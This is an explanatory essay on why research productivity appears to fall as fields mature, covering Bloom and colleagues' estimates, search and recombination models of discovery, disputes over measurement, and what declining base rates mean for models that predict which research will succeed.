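# Falling research payoffs as fields mature, and what they do to models that predict which research will succeed

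## What it means for research payoffs to fall

Research productivity is the amount of progress made per unit of research effort. For computer chips, it could be the yearly percentage growth in transistor density per researcher. In the United States, research effort has risen many times over since the 1930s while economic growth has held steady or slowed, and economists have found much the same pattern within single industries, crops and branches of medicine. By this measure, each researcher adds less than before. Economists, historians of science and, more recently, people who study AI systems for research explain this in quite different ways, and some of them think this is the wrong thing to measure.

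Bloom, Jones and colleagues set off much of the current argument with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They wrote growth as the product of research productivity and the number of researchers, so if growth holds steady while the number of researchers multiplies, research productivity must have fallen in proportion. They estimated that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

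### What counts as progress

Bloom and his co-authors measure research output in percentage terms. They define an idea as whatever raises the current level by a fixed proportion, so a field has constant research productivity only if a constant number of researchers can keep it growing at a constant rate. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper. They measure effort as an "effective" number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it includes equipment and materials as well as people.

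Whether research productivity falls can depend on whether gains are measured in percentages or absolute amounts. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence for the OECD, Clancy gives a simplified example from American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields grew from near 100 bushels to near 150, the same yearly gain was growth of 1.5% at the start and 1.0% at the end. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by percentage growth but stayed the same when measured in bushels. Clancy finds little disagreement that steady proportional gains have tended to need more and more effort, but people disagree about whether that is what "harder to find" should mean.

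Other economists count patents. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked US patents to Census records on firms and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among publicly traded firms, so even a single measure can rise or fall depending on which firms are counted.

Counts of scientific papers have a similar problem. Vincent Larivière, an information scientist at the University of Montreal, calculates that papers per researcher roughly doubled from 1996 to 2023 (Matthews 2025, *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*). But papers now list more authors, and output keeps falling once the count is weighted for this, according to *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), which raises gift authorship (listing people who contributed little) as a possible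 reason. If ten researchers who used to write one paper each now put all ten names on every paper, their raw count per person rises tenfold, while their weighted count stays the same.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) distinguish at least five measures of research payoffs and observe that "they do not move together". Much of their evidence concerns researchers who have taken up AI tools. These researchers publish more, by 23.7% to 89.3% depending on field and author background in one analysis of 2.1 million preprints. Citations have shifted towards AI-assisted work, and in experiments people using AI do better at writing and coding tasks. Neither novelty nor disruption (how far later work cites a paper instead of earlier work) shows a comparable gain, and breakthroughs have not kept pace with the number of papers.

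### Five explanations

People who agree that the chosen measure is falling still disagree about why, as *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) points out. Most of the causes they propose fit under five headings, and more than one can operate at once.

Payoffs in a research direction may fall because the easy ideas have been taken. A research direction is a line of work that shares a problem and an approach, and in which people can try ideas one after another, such as packing more transistors onto a silicon chip or breeding corn for yield. People tend to start with the ideas that look easy and promising, so the ones that remain are harder to reach or worth less. This fall in payoff is called depletion, and it can happen without anyone making a mistake. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) compares it to an orchard in which the low branches empty first,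 but says depletion is much more plausible inside one direction than across all of them. For example, progressive rock no longer produces as much that is new as it did in the 1970s, but newer genres do.

Research payoffs may fall because, as knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has to spend longer learning, or specialise more, before contributing. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. *Below the Surface* (2026) lists the consequences as later starts, work in teams and less innovative capacity per person. Good ideas may be as plentiful at the frontier as ever, but researchers take longer to get there. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a related mathematical model in which researchers either advance the frontier or absorb what others already know. In one version, knowledge advances in proportion to the square root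 of the number of researchers. Quadrupling the number of researchers therefore only doubles the rate of progress and halves progress per person, because researchers in a larger community have to spend more of their actions catching up. In this model, progress per person falls because the community grows, and the field's age need not play a part.

Payoffs may fall because research choices, or the people making them, have got worse. Works in Progress raises this as an objection to its own orchard comparison, suggesting that discoveries may be no harder to reach but researchers may be worse equipped to reach them. The possible causes it lists include careers that depend on citations, which researchers then learn to pursue for their own sake, and grant applications, which by some estimates take up nearly half of scientists' time. *Below the Surface* recalls a satirical 1948 story by the physicist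 Leo Szilard in which grant review is designed to slow science down. Age may matter too. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports that older scientists get better at linking previously unconnected work but rely on familiar references, while younger ones more often displace established ideas. Average productivity can also fall without any individual getting worse. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who show that measured productivity falls for a time as more workers of differing ability move from production into research.

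Research payoffs may also fall because results turn into growth less well than they did. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a research programme that keeps producing better seeds, which farmers don't buy because they don't know about them or are wary of the risk. Yields stagnate, and anyone who infers research productivity from yields will wrongly conclude that the breeders have become less productive. The article attributes the problem to markets, where innovative firms no longer win customers from less productive ones as they once did. This goes somewhat further than Fort and colleagues, who find that growth in a firm's patents predicts growth in its sales per worker at least as well now as four decades ago, and that the part of growth patents don't account for has declined. One reason they suggest is that firms gain less from each other's ideas. They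 also warn that patents cover only some ideas, so patentable ideas could be getting easier to find while a more important kind gets harder.

How much adding researchers, human or artificial, would speed up growth depends on what is holding growth back. If the main constraint is lower gains per researcher, more researchers are the remedy, as Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains. If the main constraint is in the markets that take up the results, extra researchers would help much less.

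Finally, the measures of research output and effort may mislead. Density is only one way to improve a chip, and Clancy reports the objection that engineers have put much of their effort into others, such as energy efficiency. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, can slow because consumers spend more on services or workers move around the country less. Effort can be mismeasured too. When Growiec, McAdam and Mućk added research capital (the equipment and facilities researchers use) to an equation for US patent applications between 1968 and 2019, they found a rising trend of about 1% in the productivity of research labour. They concluded that research capital, rather than ideas, was scarce.

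Falling payoffs are partly counteracted by replenishment, the appearance of new easy problems when an instrument or method makes it practical to try ideas that were out of reach. The usual comparison is to oil drillers, who exhaust the shallow deposits and then reach deeper ones with better drills and surveys. Steam power gave way to electricity, the combustion engine and the semiconductor, and some critics of Bloom and colleagues argue that most progress happens through such jumps, so falling productivity within each technology proves little. Bloom and colleagues reply that if new technologies made up for the exhaustion of old ones, research productivity for the whole economy would hold steady, and they find that it has fallen too. This is a good reply only for readers who accept economic growth as a measure of new ideas.

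### Base rate, selection skill and hit rate

A payoff per unit of effort depends in part on how many attempts succeed, and here a little algebra helps to keep the first and third explanations, taken ideas and bad choices, from running together. Imagine all the ideas that researchers could try in some direction. The share of them that would succeed if tried is the base rate, written π. A chooser, who may be a scientist, a grant panel or a computer program, picks some of them. Selection skill is how well the chooser separates the ideas that would succeed from the ideas that would fail, and two numbers describe it: *s*, the share of good ideas that the chooser picks, and *f*, the share of bad ideas that the chooser picks along with them. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of picked ideas that succeed:

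h = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The hit rate is the number of good picks divided by the total number of picks. For example, a chooser with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 picks 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. If the base rate is 30%, a pool of 1,000 candidate ideas holds 300 good ideas and 700 bad ones. The chooser picks 240 of the good and 140 of the bad, for a hit rate of 240/380, or 63%. If the base rate is 5%, the pool holds 50 good ideas and 950 bad ones. The same chooser picks 40 of the good and 190 of the bad, and the hit rate is 40/230, or 17%.

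The chooser is the same in both cases. If anything, it looks more useful in the second, where its 17% hit rate is about three and a half times the base rate, which is what picking at random would give. In the first case, 63% is only a little over twice the base rate. To get back to 63% at the lower base rate while still catching 80% of the good ideas, the chooser would have to pick about 2.5% of the bad ideas instead of 20%.

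In practice, people mostly see hit rates, which can fall because the base rate fell or because selection got worse. Suppose the hit rate falls from 63% to 40%. The base rate may have dropped from 30% to about 14% while selection skill stayed the same. Or the base rate may have stayed at 30% while the chooser became careless and began to pick about 51% of the bad ideas, up from 20%. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the ideas nobody picked, or a separate test of the chooser. Carelessness can't explain every drop, though, because with a base rate of 30%, a hit rate of 17% would require a chooser who does worse than chance.

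The formula also treats every success as equally valuable and every attempt as equally expensive, which is often false. Depletion can leave good ideas just as common but smaller or more expensive to test. The burden of knowledge mostly raises the cost of an attempt, and poor adoption lowers the economic value of a success, but neither has to change the hit rate.

Falling payoffs matter for value models, which learn from past outcomes to predict the payoff of a proposed experiment or direction. These models are appealing now that AI agents can try so many ideas so easily. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), agents can explore many directions without any sense of which ones deserve it, and *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) gives an economic argument that the ability to pick out valuable contributions matters more as research gets easier to produce. But past outcomes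 come from particular years in the life of a field. Suppose a value model learned from the early period of a direction, when 30% of the ideas in it would have worked, and a laboratory now uses the model to rank proposals in the same direction, where only 5% would. What happens to the model's predictions, and if they go wrong, can the laboratory detect and correct the errors before doing the work the model was supposed to save?

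## Models of search that explain why discoveries get harder

How far a value model goes wrong depends on why payoffs fell, and economists have several mathematical accounts of how that could happen. Most of them connect to one equation, the idea production function, which gives the rate of progress from research effort and the level already reached:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level reached, for example transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is the research effort at that moment. A constant normally stands in front, but the right choice of units makes it 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

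growth rate of A = A^(−β) · E^λ

Charles Jones, a co-author of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (not Benjamin Jones, who named the burden of knowledge), introduced the equation in 1995 to describe total factor productivity. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys how economists have since fitted it to chips, crops, medicine and software.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the rate by only 1.41, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

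The exponent β sets how quickly progress gets harder as the level A rises. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever. If β is above 0, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth from a given effort by 2^β.

If β = λ = 1, then A^(1−β) = 1 and the equation becomes dA/dt = E. Each researcher adds the same absolute amount to A every year, whatever its level. Two researchers who each add one unit a year produce 2% growth when A is 100, 1% when it is 200, and 0.5% when it is 400. Research productivity, measured as percentage growth per researcher, therefore halves each time A doubles.

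In Clancy's corn example, steady effort adds a steady 1.5 bushels a year, which fits the case where β equals 1. When β is between 0 and 1, the same effort adds more in absolute terms as the level rises but less as a percentage. When β is above 1, it adds less on both counts. So the disagreement over what "harder to find" should mean is largely about whether β has to be above 0 or above 1.

A grows at a steady percentage rate only if A^(−β) · E^λ stays constant, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. If λ/β is one half, effort that grows 4% a year produces 2% growth in A. If effort stops growing, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth falls towards zero. If effort shrinks, A levels off. With β = λ = 1, growth that starts at 2% and effort that falls by 1% a year, a formula in Jones's lecture slides puts the final level of A at three times its starting value. A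 field can therefore stop advancing because people leave it, even when there is no limit to the ideas left to find.

### Breaking a record

The idea production function describes falling research productivity but does not explain it. Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), later developed into *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), attributes the fall to records becoming harder to break. In the 1994 paper, each new idea is a way of making some product, and its quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution. Producers use the best method found so far, which is never forgotten, so a new idea matters only if it is better than every earlier one.

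Suppose researchers have tried n ideas and are about to try one more. If the quality of each idea is an independent draw from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the newest one is the best is 1/(n + 1). That chance is one in ten after 9 tries and one in a hundred after 99. This is true for any distribution in which exact ties don't happen.

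The expected number of records in n tries is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. On average, a hundred tries produce about five records, a thousand produce seven and a half, and ten thousand produce just under ten. A tenfold increase in tries therefore adds only a little over two records.

In this model, discoveries get harder because each new idea has to beat the best one found so far. The quality of candidate ideas doesn't decline, since researchers don't use up the easiest ones first. If "success" means improving on the state of the art, its base rate falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of ideas tried.

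How much each record improves on the last depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how rare very good ideas are. Kortum used a Pareto tail, in which the chance that an idea scores above x is x^(−a), so a larger a means a thinner tail. Among n ideas, the expected number that score above x is n · x^(−a). The best idea's score is roughly the x at which that number equals one, which is n^(1/a). Doubling the record therefore takes 2^a times as many total tries, or eight times as many if a = 3. In that case, a laboratory that tries 1,000 ideas a year would typically reach a score of 10 after one year, 20 after eight years and 40 after sixty-four.

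This leads straight back to the idea production function. If A = n^(1/a) and researchers make E tries a year, then

dA/dt = (1/a) · A^(1−a) · E

which is the same equation with λ = 1 and β = a, apart from the constant 1/a. A thinner tail and a larger β are the same thing here.

The United States granted its own inventors about 40,000 patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985, although the number of researchers rose enormously and productivity kept growing. Kortum chose the Pareto tail to explain this pattern. In his model, the rate of new records is current research divided by the stock of all past research, so research that grows at a steady rate yields a steady stream of patents. With a Pareto tail, each record is on average the same percentage better than the one before (50% better if a = 3), so a steady stream of patents gives steady percentage growth. Kortum proved that only a Pareto tail does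 this. People keep paying for ever rarer records because the growing economy makes each record more valuable.

Search models predict quite different futures if the distribution of idea quality does not have a Pareto tail. An exponential tail is thinner than any Pareto tail, and a bounded distribution has a best possible idea.

| Distribution of ideas | Typical best after 1,000 tries | Typical best after 1,000,000 tries | Effect of doubling the total tries |
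|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail, a = 3 | 10 | 100 | Raises the best by about 26% |
| Exponential tail | 6.9 | 13.8 | Adds about 0.7, whatever the level |
| Bounded, all scores from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Halves the remaining gap to 1 |

In all three rows, the chance that the next idea sets a record is about one in a thousand after 1,000 tries and one in a million after 1,000,000. Counting successes without measuring their size therefore can't distinguish a field that is approaching its ceiling from one that could improve forever. Some fields have known ceilings. For example, the codes that protect data sent over noisy lines are now very close to the limit set by information theory.

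Kortum's model doesn't fit the data after 1985 well. In 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to US inventors. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, points out that on Kortum's assumptions the rise in patents would have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened. Changes in patent law may account for part of the rise. But the number of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified from their wording, also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though unevenly, with a fairly flat period between 1950 and 1980.

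Kortum also had trouble with the size of a. When he set the model to match actual productivity growth, it predicted more research spending than the United States had. When he set it to match statistical estimates of how productivity responds to research, which put a above 10, the predicted spending was about right, but industrial research explained only 10–20% of productivity growth. With a above 10, doubling the record would take more than a thousand times as many tries.

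### Old ideas as ingredients

If search were purely random, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Tom Cunningham points out this odd implication in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay on innovation. Real discoveries, however, come in an order because people build them out of earlier ones.

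Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) compares research to plant breeding, where a station crosses existing varieties to get new ones and can then cross the new ones too. In the simplest version of the model, researchers pair two existing ideas and, with enough effort and some luck, get a third. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, twenty make 190, and a hundred make 4,950. Each new idea can be paired with every existing one, so the number of untried combinations grows even as researchers work through them.

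Payoffs can still fall, because somebody has to test the combinations and most of them are worthless. The economist George Akerlof reportedly asked at an early seminar on the subject whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to process new ideas, since there will always be more of them than we can develop.

Jones applied record-breaking to combinations of ingredients. Each recipe includes or omits each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes and twenty make about a million. With an exponential tail, the best of a thousand scores 6.9 and the best of a million 13.8, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. Steady percentage growth no longer needs a Pareto tail, because the number of tries grows fast enough to make up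 for a thinner one.

Discoveries still get harder in Jones's model. If each researcher can work through the recipes for one new ingredient a year, going from 10 ingredients to 20 takes ten researcher-years, and going from 20 to 40 takes twenty. Since quality is proportional to the number of ingredients, each researcher adds a fixed amount to quality, which is the β = λ = 1 case again. In Kortum's model, each researcher finds fewer records over time, all of the same proportional size. In this version of Jones's model, each researcher keeps finding records at the same rate, but the percentage improvements shrink. Jones thinks the rising patent counts fit his version better.

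The weak point of Jones's model is its assumption that researchers can evaluate a number of recipes that doubles with every new ingredient, which Weitzman thought they couldn't do. Jones replies that people may be able to dismiss bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, at a glance, as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. If so, his result relies on researchers who are already very good at judging ideas they haven't tried.

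The result also depends on how thick the distribution's tail is. With a slightly thicker tail (a lognormal distribution), growth in the same model speeds up without limit. With a thinner one (the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for life expectancy), even this explosive growth in the number of recipes adds only a fixed amount each year.

Direct evidence for recombination is patchy. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that half of US patents in the 1800s combined known technologies in a new way, and that more than three quarters have done so in recent decades. This finding describes how inventors work, but it doesn't settle whether combining old ideas keeps progress going. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the theory as mathematically well developed and the empirical support as limited and often inconclusive.

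In more recent models, some combinations are harder to reach than others. In Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), *Bridging Distant Ideas*, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Nearby ideas are easier to combine but yield small improvements, while distant ones fail more often but earn more when they succeed. AI tools make distant combinations relatively easier, which at first pushes firms towards them. But the tools also help competitors overtake each innovation sooner, which cuts short the profits that justified the risk. Under certain conditions, firms return to nearby combinations once AI does enough of the research. If that happened in practice, improvements could become smaller even as distant combinations became easier to make.

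### What past results can teach a predictor

If every payoff is an independent random draw, as Kortum assumed, past results carry no information about which of two untried ideas is better. They do reveal something about the overall distribution of payoffs, and their number gives the chance that the next draw will set a record. But however much data a value model had, it would have to give every untried idea the same score. It would therefore select the same fraction of good ideas as of bad ones, and its hit rate would equal the base rate.

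Cunningham contrasts this random landscape with two others. In a rugged landscape, neighbouring ideas have similar payoffs but distant ones are unrelated. Suppose a dose of 10 scored 4 and a dose of 20 scored 8. If the payoff follows a random walk, the best guess for a dose of 15 is 6, and a result from a dose of 50 would not change that guess. Predictions are good only close to ideas that people have already tried, and need only simple arithmetic. In a regular landscape, a pattern links distant points, so every past result can improve every prediction. Cunningham puts protein folding and the search for candidate drugs in this group, and the discovery of new species in the random one. He expects AI to speed up research a great deal where there is a pattern to find, but very little where people can learn the answer only by testing.

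The number of tests needed to find the best design depends on how much its parts interact. A design with ten parts, each either on or off, has 1,024 possible versions. If each part contributes independently and tests are exact, eleven tests are enough to work out all 1,024 payoffs, one with everything off and one for each part switched on alone. If every part's contribution depends on all the others, the payoffs have no usable pattern and finding the best design takes 1,024 tests. The NK model, used by biologists and management researchers, covers the range in between by having each of N parts depend on K others.

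Most research probably falls somewhere in that range. Cunningham notes that search is usually directed, as when Edison tested filaments for his light bulb, which only makes sense if people can tell something about an idea before trying it. Jones accepts that recipes which share ingredients may have similar payoffs, but expects his results to hold if the similarity falls off quickly.

Payoffs can also fall because the structure of a field lets researchers predict which ideas will work and try those first. Suppose 30 out of 100 ideas would work. Someone who picks at random succeeds about three times in every ten tries throughout, while someone who ranks the ideas perfectly succeeds on the first 30 tries and fails on the other 70. A steep drop after a good run may therefore be a sign that the early ideas were well chosen.

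### Many models for the same curve

Nearly all of these models predict falling research productivity, so observing it does little to show which one is right. A Pareto tail can produce it, as can a thinner tail with recombination, or the burden of knowledge with no change in the ideas themselves. Kortum, for example, explained the same fall in patents per researcher in two different ways. In an earlier paper, he concluded that it must be partly due to inventors patenting a smaller share of their inventions. His 1994 model assumes that this share never changed, and fits the fall with rarer and more valuable inventions.

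Even within the idea production function, a steady trend determines only the ratio λ/β. If effort grows 4% a year and A grows 2%, then λ = 1 with β = 2 fits perfectly, and so does λ = 0.5 with β = 1. Yet if a government doubled research effort overnight, growth would at first double with λ = 1 but rise by only 41% with λ = 0.5. Telling the two apart requires sudden changes in effort or very good data. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice, the data often fit no better with a measure of effort in the equation than with λ set to 0, which would mean that effort doesn't matter.

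The past curve also doesn't determine what comes next. Jones's slides show one line for the past and three continuations, in which ideas run out, arrive in waves with each new general-purpose technology, or get easier to find. The chess program Stockfish improved fairly smoothly for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Nobody could have used the earlier curve to predict that jump.

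The models differ over how many attempts each success takes and how big the successes are, but few fields record failed attempts. Economists usually have to use research effort as a stand-in for the number of attempts, and they often can't measure effort either. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light in their study but gave up because research into electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the drop, and they didn't know how to count it all.

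## Research effort set against results in industry and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues could measure how far payoffs have fallen without deciding which model of search is right, because they needed only one data series on effort and another on results for each field. The need for both series limited what they could study. They considered the price of light, the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, solar panels and gene sequencing before settling on computer chips, four crops, several areas of medicine, publicly traded firms and the US economy as a whole.

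Figures for single products can test an argument that several economists made in the late 1990s. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of product, so a growing number of researchers may spread out over them, with the same number working on each product and achieving as much as ever. Figures for the whole economy can't rule this out because they don't show how many researchers work on each product.

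### The chip calculation

Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. In 2014 that was about $90,000, so $9 billion of spending counted as 100,000 researchers. They divided by a wage instead of adjusting for consumer prices because the theory they were testing holds that a constant number of people can sustain constant growth. If an economy always spends the same share of its income on research, its spending rises as it gets richer, but the number of people that spending could hire does not. Dividing by pay also gives less weight to weaker researchers, as long as employers pay them less.

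For chips, the result is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a growth rate of (ln 2)/2, or 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues took that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. For effort, they added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world, and found that it could hire 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. If effort in 1971 is 1, then

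research productivity in 1971 = 35 / 1 = 35

research productivity in 2014 = 35 / 18 = 1.9

Research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Growth was assumed to be constant, so the whole fall comes from the rise in research effort.

Estimates of how far research productivity has fallen for Moore's Law depend on which research spending is counted. By 2010 only 8% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, down from 75% in 1970, so much of its later research may have had nothing to do with denser chips. Bloom and colleagues estimated a fall by a factor of 8 when they weighted each firm's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, and by a factor of 26 when they used a broader count. For Intel alone the factor was 347, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research.

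The β in the idea production function can be used to compare chips with other fields. With λ = 1, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in the level. For chips that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so each doubling of density takes about 14% more researchers than the one before. Compounded over the 21 or 22 doublings in 43 years, that is about an 18-fold increase in researchers. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while the level rose by about 1.5%, so β is more than 3. Each doubling of the economy's productivity would then cut the growth from a given research effort to less than an eighth.

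By this measure, chips are one of the easiest things to keep improving. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity in chips fell so fast because research effort grew so fast, probably in response to demand for better ones.

### Other industries and the whole economy

For the whole US economy, the result is measured as growth in total factor productivity, which averaged 1.82% a year in the 1930s and 1.01% from 2000 to 2014. Research effort, which here also includes spending on software, books and films, rose by a factor of 23 between those periods. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of (1.82/1.01) × 23, or about 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, because growth slowed by a factor of less than two. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

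The 2020 article and the 2017 working paper agree on the factors of 18 and 41. The working paper gives these results for a selection of cases:

| Result measured | Period | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23 times | Fell by a factor of 41 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 times | Fell by a factor of 18 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 times | Fell by a factor of 52 |
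| Corn yield, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5 times | Fell by a factor of 12 |
| Cotton yield, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times | Rose by a factor of about 1.7 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 times | Fell by a factor of 5 |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer trials | 1975–2006 | 16 times | Fell by a factor of 23 |
| Sales of public firms | Three decades | 4 times | Fell by a factor of 9 |

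For crops, the size of the fall in research payoffs depends heavily on whether the measure of effort includes research on herbicides and pesticides. Including it turns the fall into a rise for cotton. Soybeans and wheat were more like corn.

Medical research spending is hard to separate by disease, so Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials, though other studies usually count papers as output. Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, research productivity rose for cancer overall and for breast cancer. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. A value model trained on data from that first decade would have learned that cancer trials were becoming more productive.

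Bloom and colleagues measure a firm's research results by its growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over each decade. Among the 469 firms whose sales they could follow over three decades, research productivity rose in about 12%, stayed roughly constant in about 4% and fell in the rest. They excluded decades in which a firm's sales shrank, reasoning that research can't have caused the decline. This could bias the sample, but productivity still fell by a factor of 7.9 when they kept those firms in and set their growth to 1%. Sales can change for many reasons unrelated to ideas, and Bloom and colleagues consider these data weaker than their case studies.

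All these figures assume that λ is 1. When Bloom and colleagues set it to 3/4 to allow for duplicated work, the yearly fall for chips shrank from 6.8% to 5.1%, and most of the other falls shrank by a similar proportion.

### The unit in which ideas are counted

All of this depends on counting an idea as a fixed percentage gain. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, published online in 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues recalculate the chip result assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead. Transistors per chip were increasing about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold.

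Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues define an idea differently in different fields. In medicine, an idea is a fixed number of years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen roughly linearly. Crop yields have also risen roughly linearly, but there an idea is a percentage increase. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the unit to fit the historical pace of progress makes the output of ideas constant by definition, so measured research productivity can change only when the number of researchers does.

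That criticism is fair for the chip calculation, which assumes constant growth, but less fair for the others. The years of life saved by falling cancer deaths rose and then fell, and crop yields and total factor productivity could both have grown faster as effort increased.

In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and his co-authors wrote that they study exponential growth because it underlies the rise in living standards, and that ideas have no natural unit. If even steady absolute gains take exponentially growing effort, as with life expectancy, then exponential growth must be harder still. This answers the objection as far as growth is concerned, but it doesn't show that ideas in the ordinary sense have become scarcer. Guzey and colleagues complain that the economists left out their own caveat about their paper's title when they told business readers that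 "unique, original, and untapped ideas" were becoming more expensive to find.

Neither unit measures what the gains are worth, which is usually what matters to anyone deciding where to put the next researcher. Adding a number of transistors that would have transformed a chip in 1971 would make no noticeable difference to one today, so the 64,000-fold rise isn't a good guide to value. But the value of another 35% increase in density could also have changed a great deal since 1971.

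### How solid the numbers are

Guzey and colleagues also list four assumptions that together would reverse the chip result. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the factor of 18 to 8, as Bloom and colleagues themselves found. If half of that research now goes into things like solar cells and sensors, the factor falls to 4. If the best engineers have left for software and the typical chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas as before, it falls to 1. If firms have also become so old and bureaucratic that getting an idea into production is twice as hard, it falls to 0.5, which would mean that ideas have become easier to find.

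Leaving out irrelevant research is a reasonable correction. An employee of two of the semiconductor firms told Guzey and colleagues that much of the work there has nothing to do with transistor density. Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which don't manufacture their own chips, together count as 102,000 researchers in the 2014 data.

The figure for talent is a guess, but it addresses a weakness in the method. Dividing spending by the average wage adjusts for ability only if pay reflects ability. In 1976, just before he left to work at Apple full time, Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 as a Hewlett-Packard engineer, about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. If a firm loses ten engineers like him and replaces them with a thousand ordinary ones, its measured effort rises sharply, even though it may have no more ideas than before.

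The assumption about bureaucracy is different because it would explain why each researcher now achieves less. Guzey and colleagues argue that nobody should put much weight on a factor as precise as 18, but they don't believe that the number of researchers needed to double chip density stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone really believes that the same effective number of equally able researchers was pushing Moore's law forward in 1975 and in 2005.

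For the whole economy, the dispute is about total factor productivity. It fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, which, taken literally, means that research productivity was negative. Over the same period, crop yields rose by 16% and the number of transistors on a leading chip went from 3,500 to 134,000. Guzey and colleagues also point out that Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, and that the statistics leave out most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia.

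Total factor productivity is a poor guide to innovation over a decade, but it is hard to see how mismeasurement could explain a 41-fold fall in research productivity. For research productivity to have stayed at its 1930s level with 23 times the effort, total factor productivity would have had to grow by 42% a year between 2000 and 2014, when the official figure was about 1%. Free services are valuable, but not enough to close that gap. Measurement error could still account for the smaller part of the fall, which comes from slower growth rather than increased research effort.

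### Counting patents instead

Crop yields, company sales and total factor productivity measure new ideas only indirectly. Fort and colleagues tried to measure them more directly by using patents. Their panel covers nearly all private US employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Their first results match the pattern Bloom and colleagues found, with research spending rising threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They then looked separately at the step from research spending to patents and the step from patents to growth.

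In the first step, they found no general decline. Patents, citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents all rose relative to research spending. Breakthrough patents are those whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Asterisk, using the 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's patents per research dollar rose by 50% from 1977, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. It also reports that breakthroughs per dollar tripled.

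Additional research spending also seems to yield more patents than it used to. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents, and by the mid-2010s about 39% more (based on estimated elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48). These are correlations within firms, so they don't prove that the spending caused the patents. Fort and colleagues also tested whether firms in general were patenting less at a given level of spending, and found a statistically significant decline in only two of 18 versions of the test.

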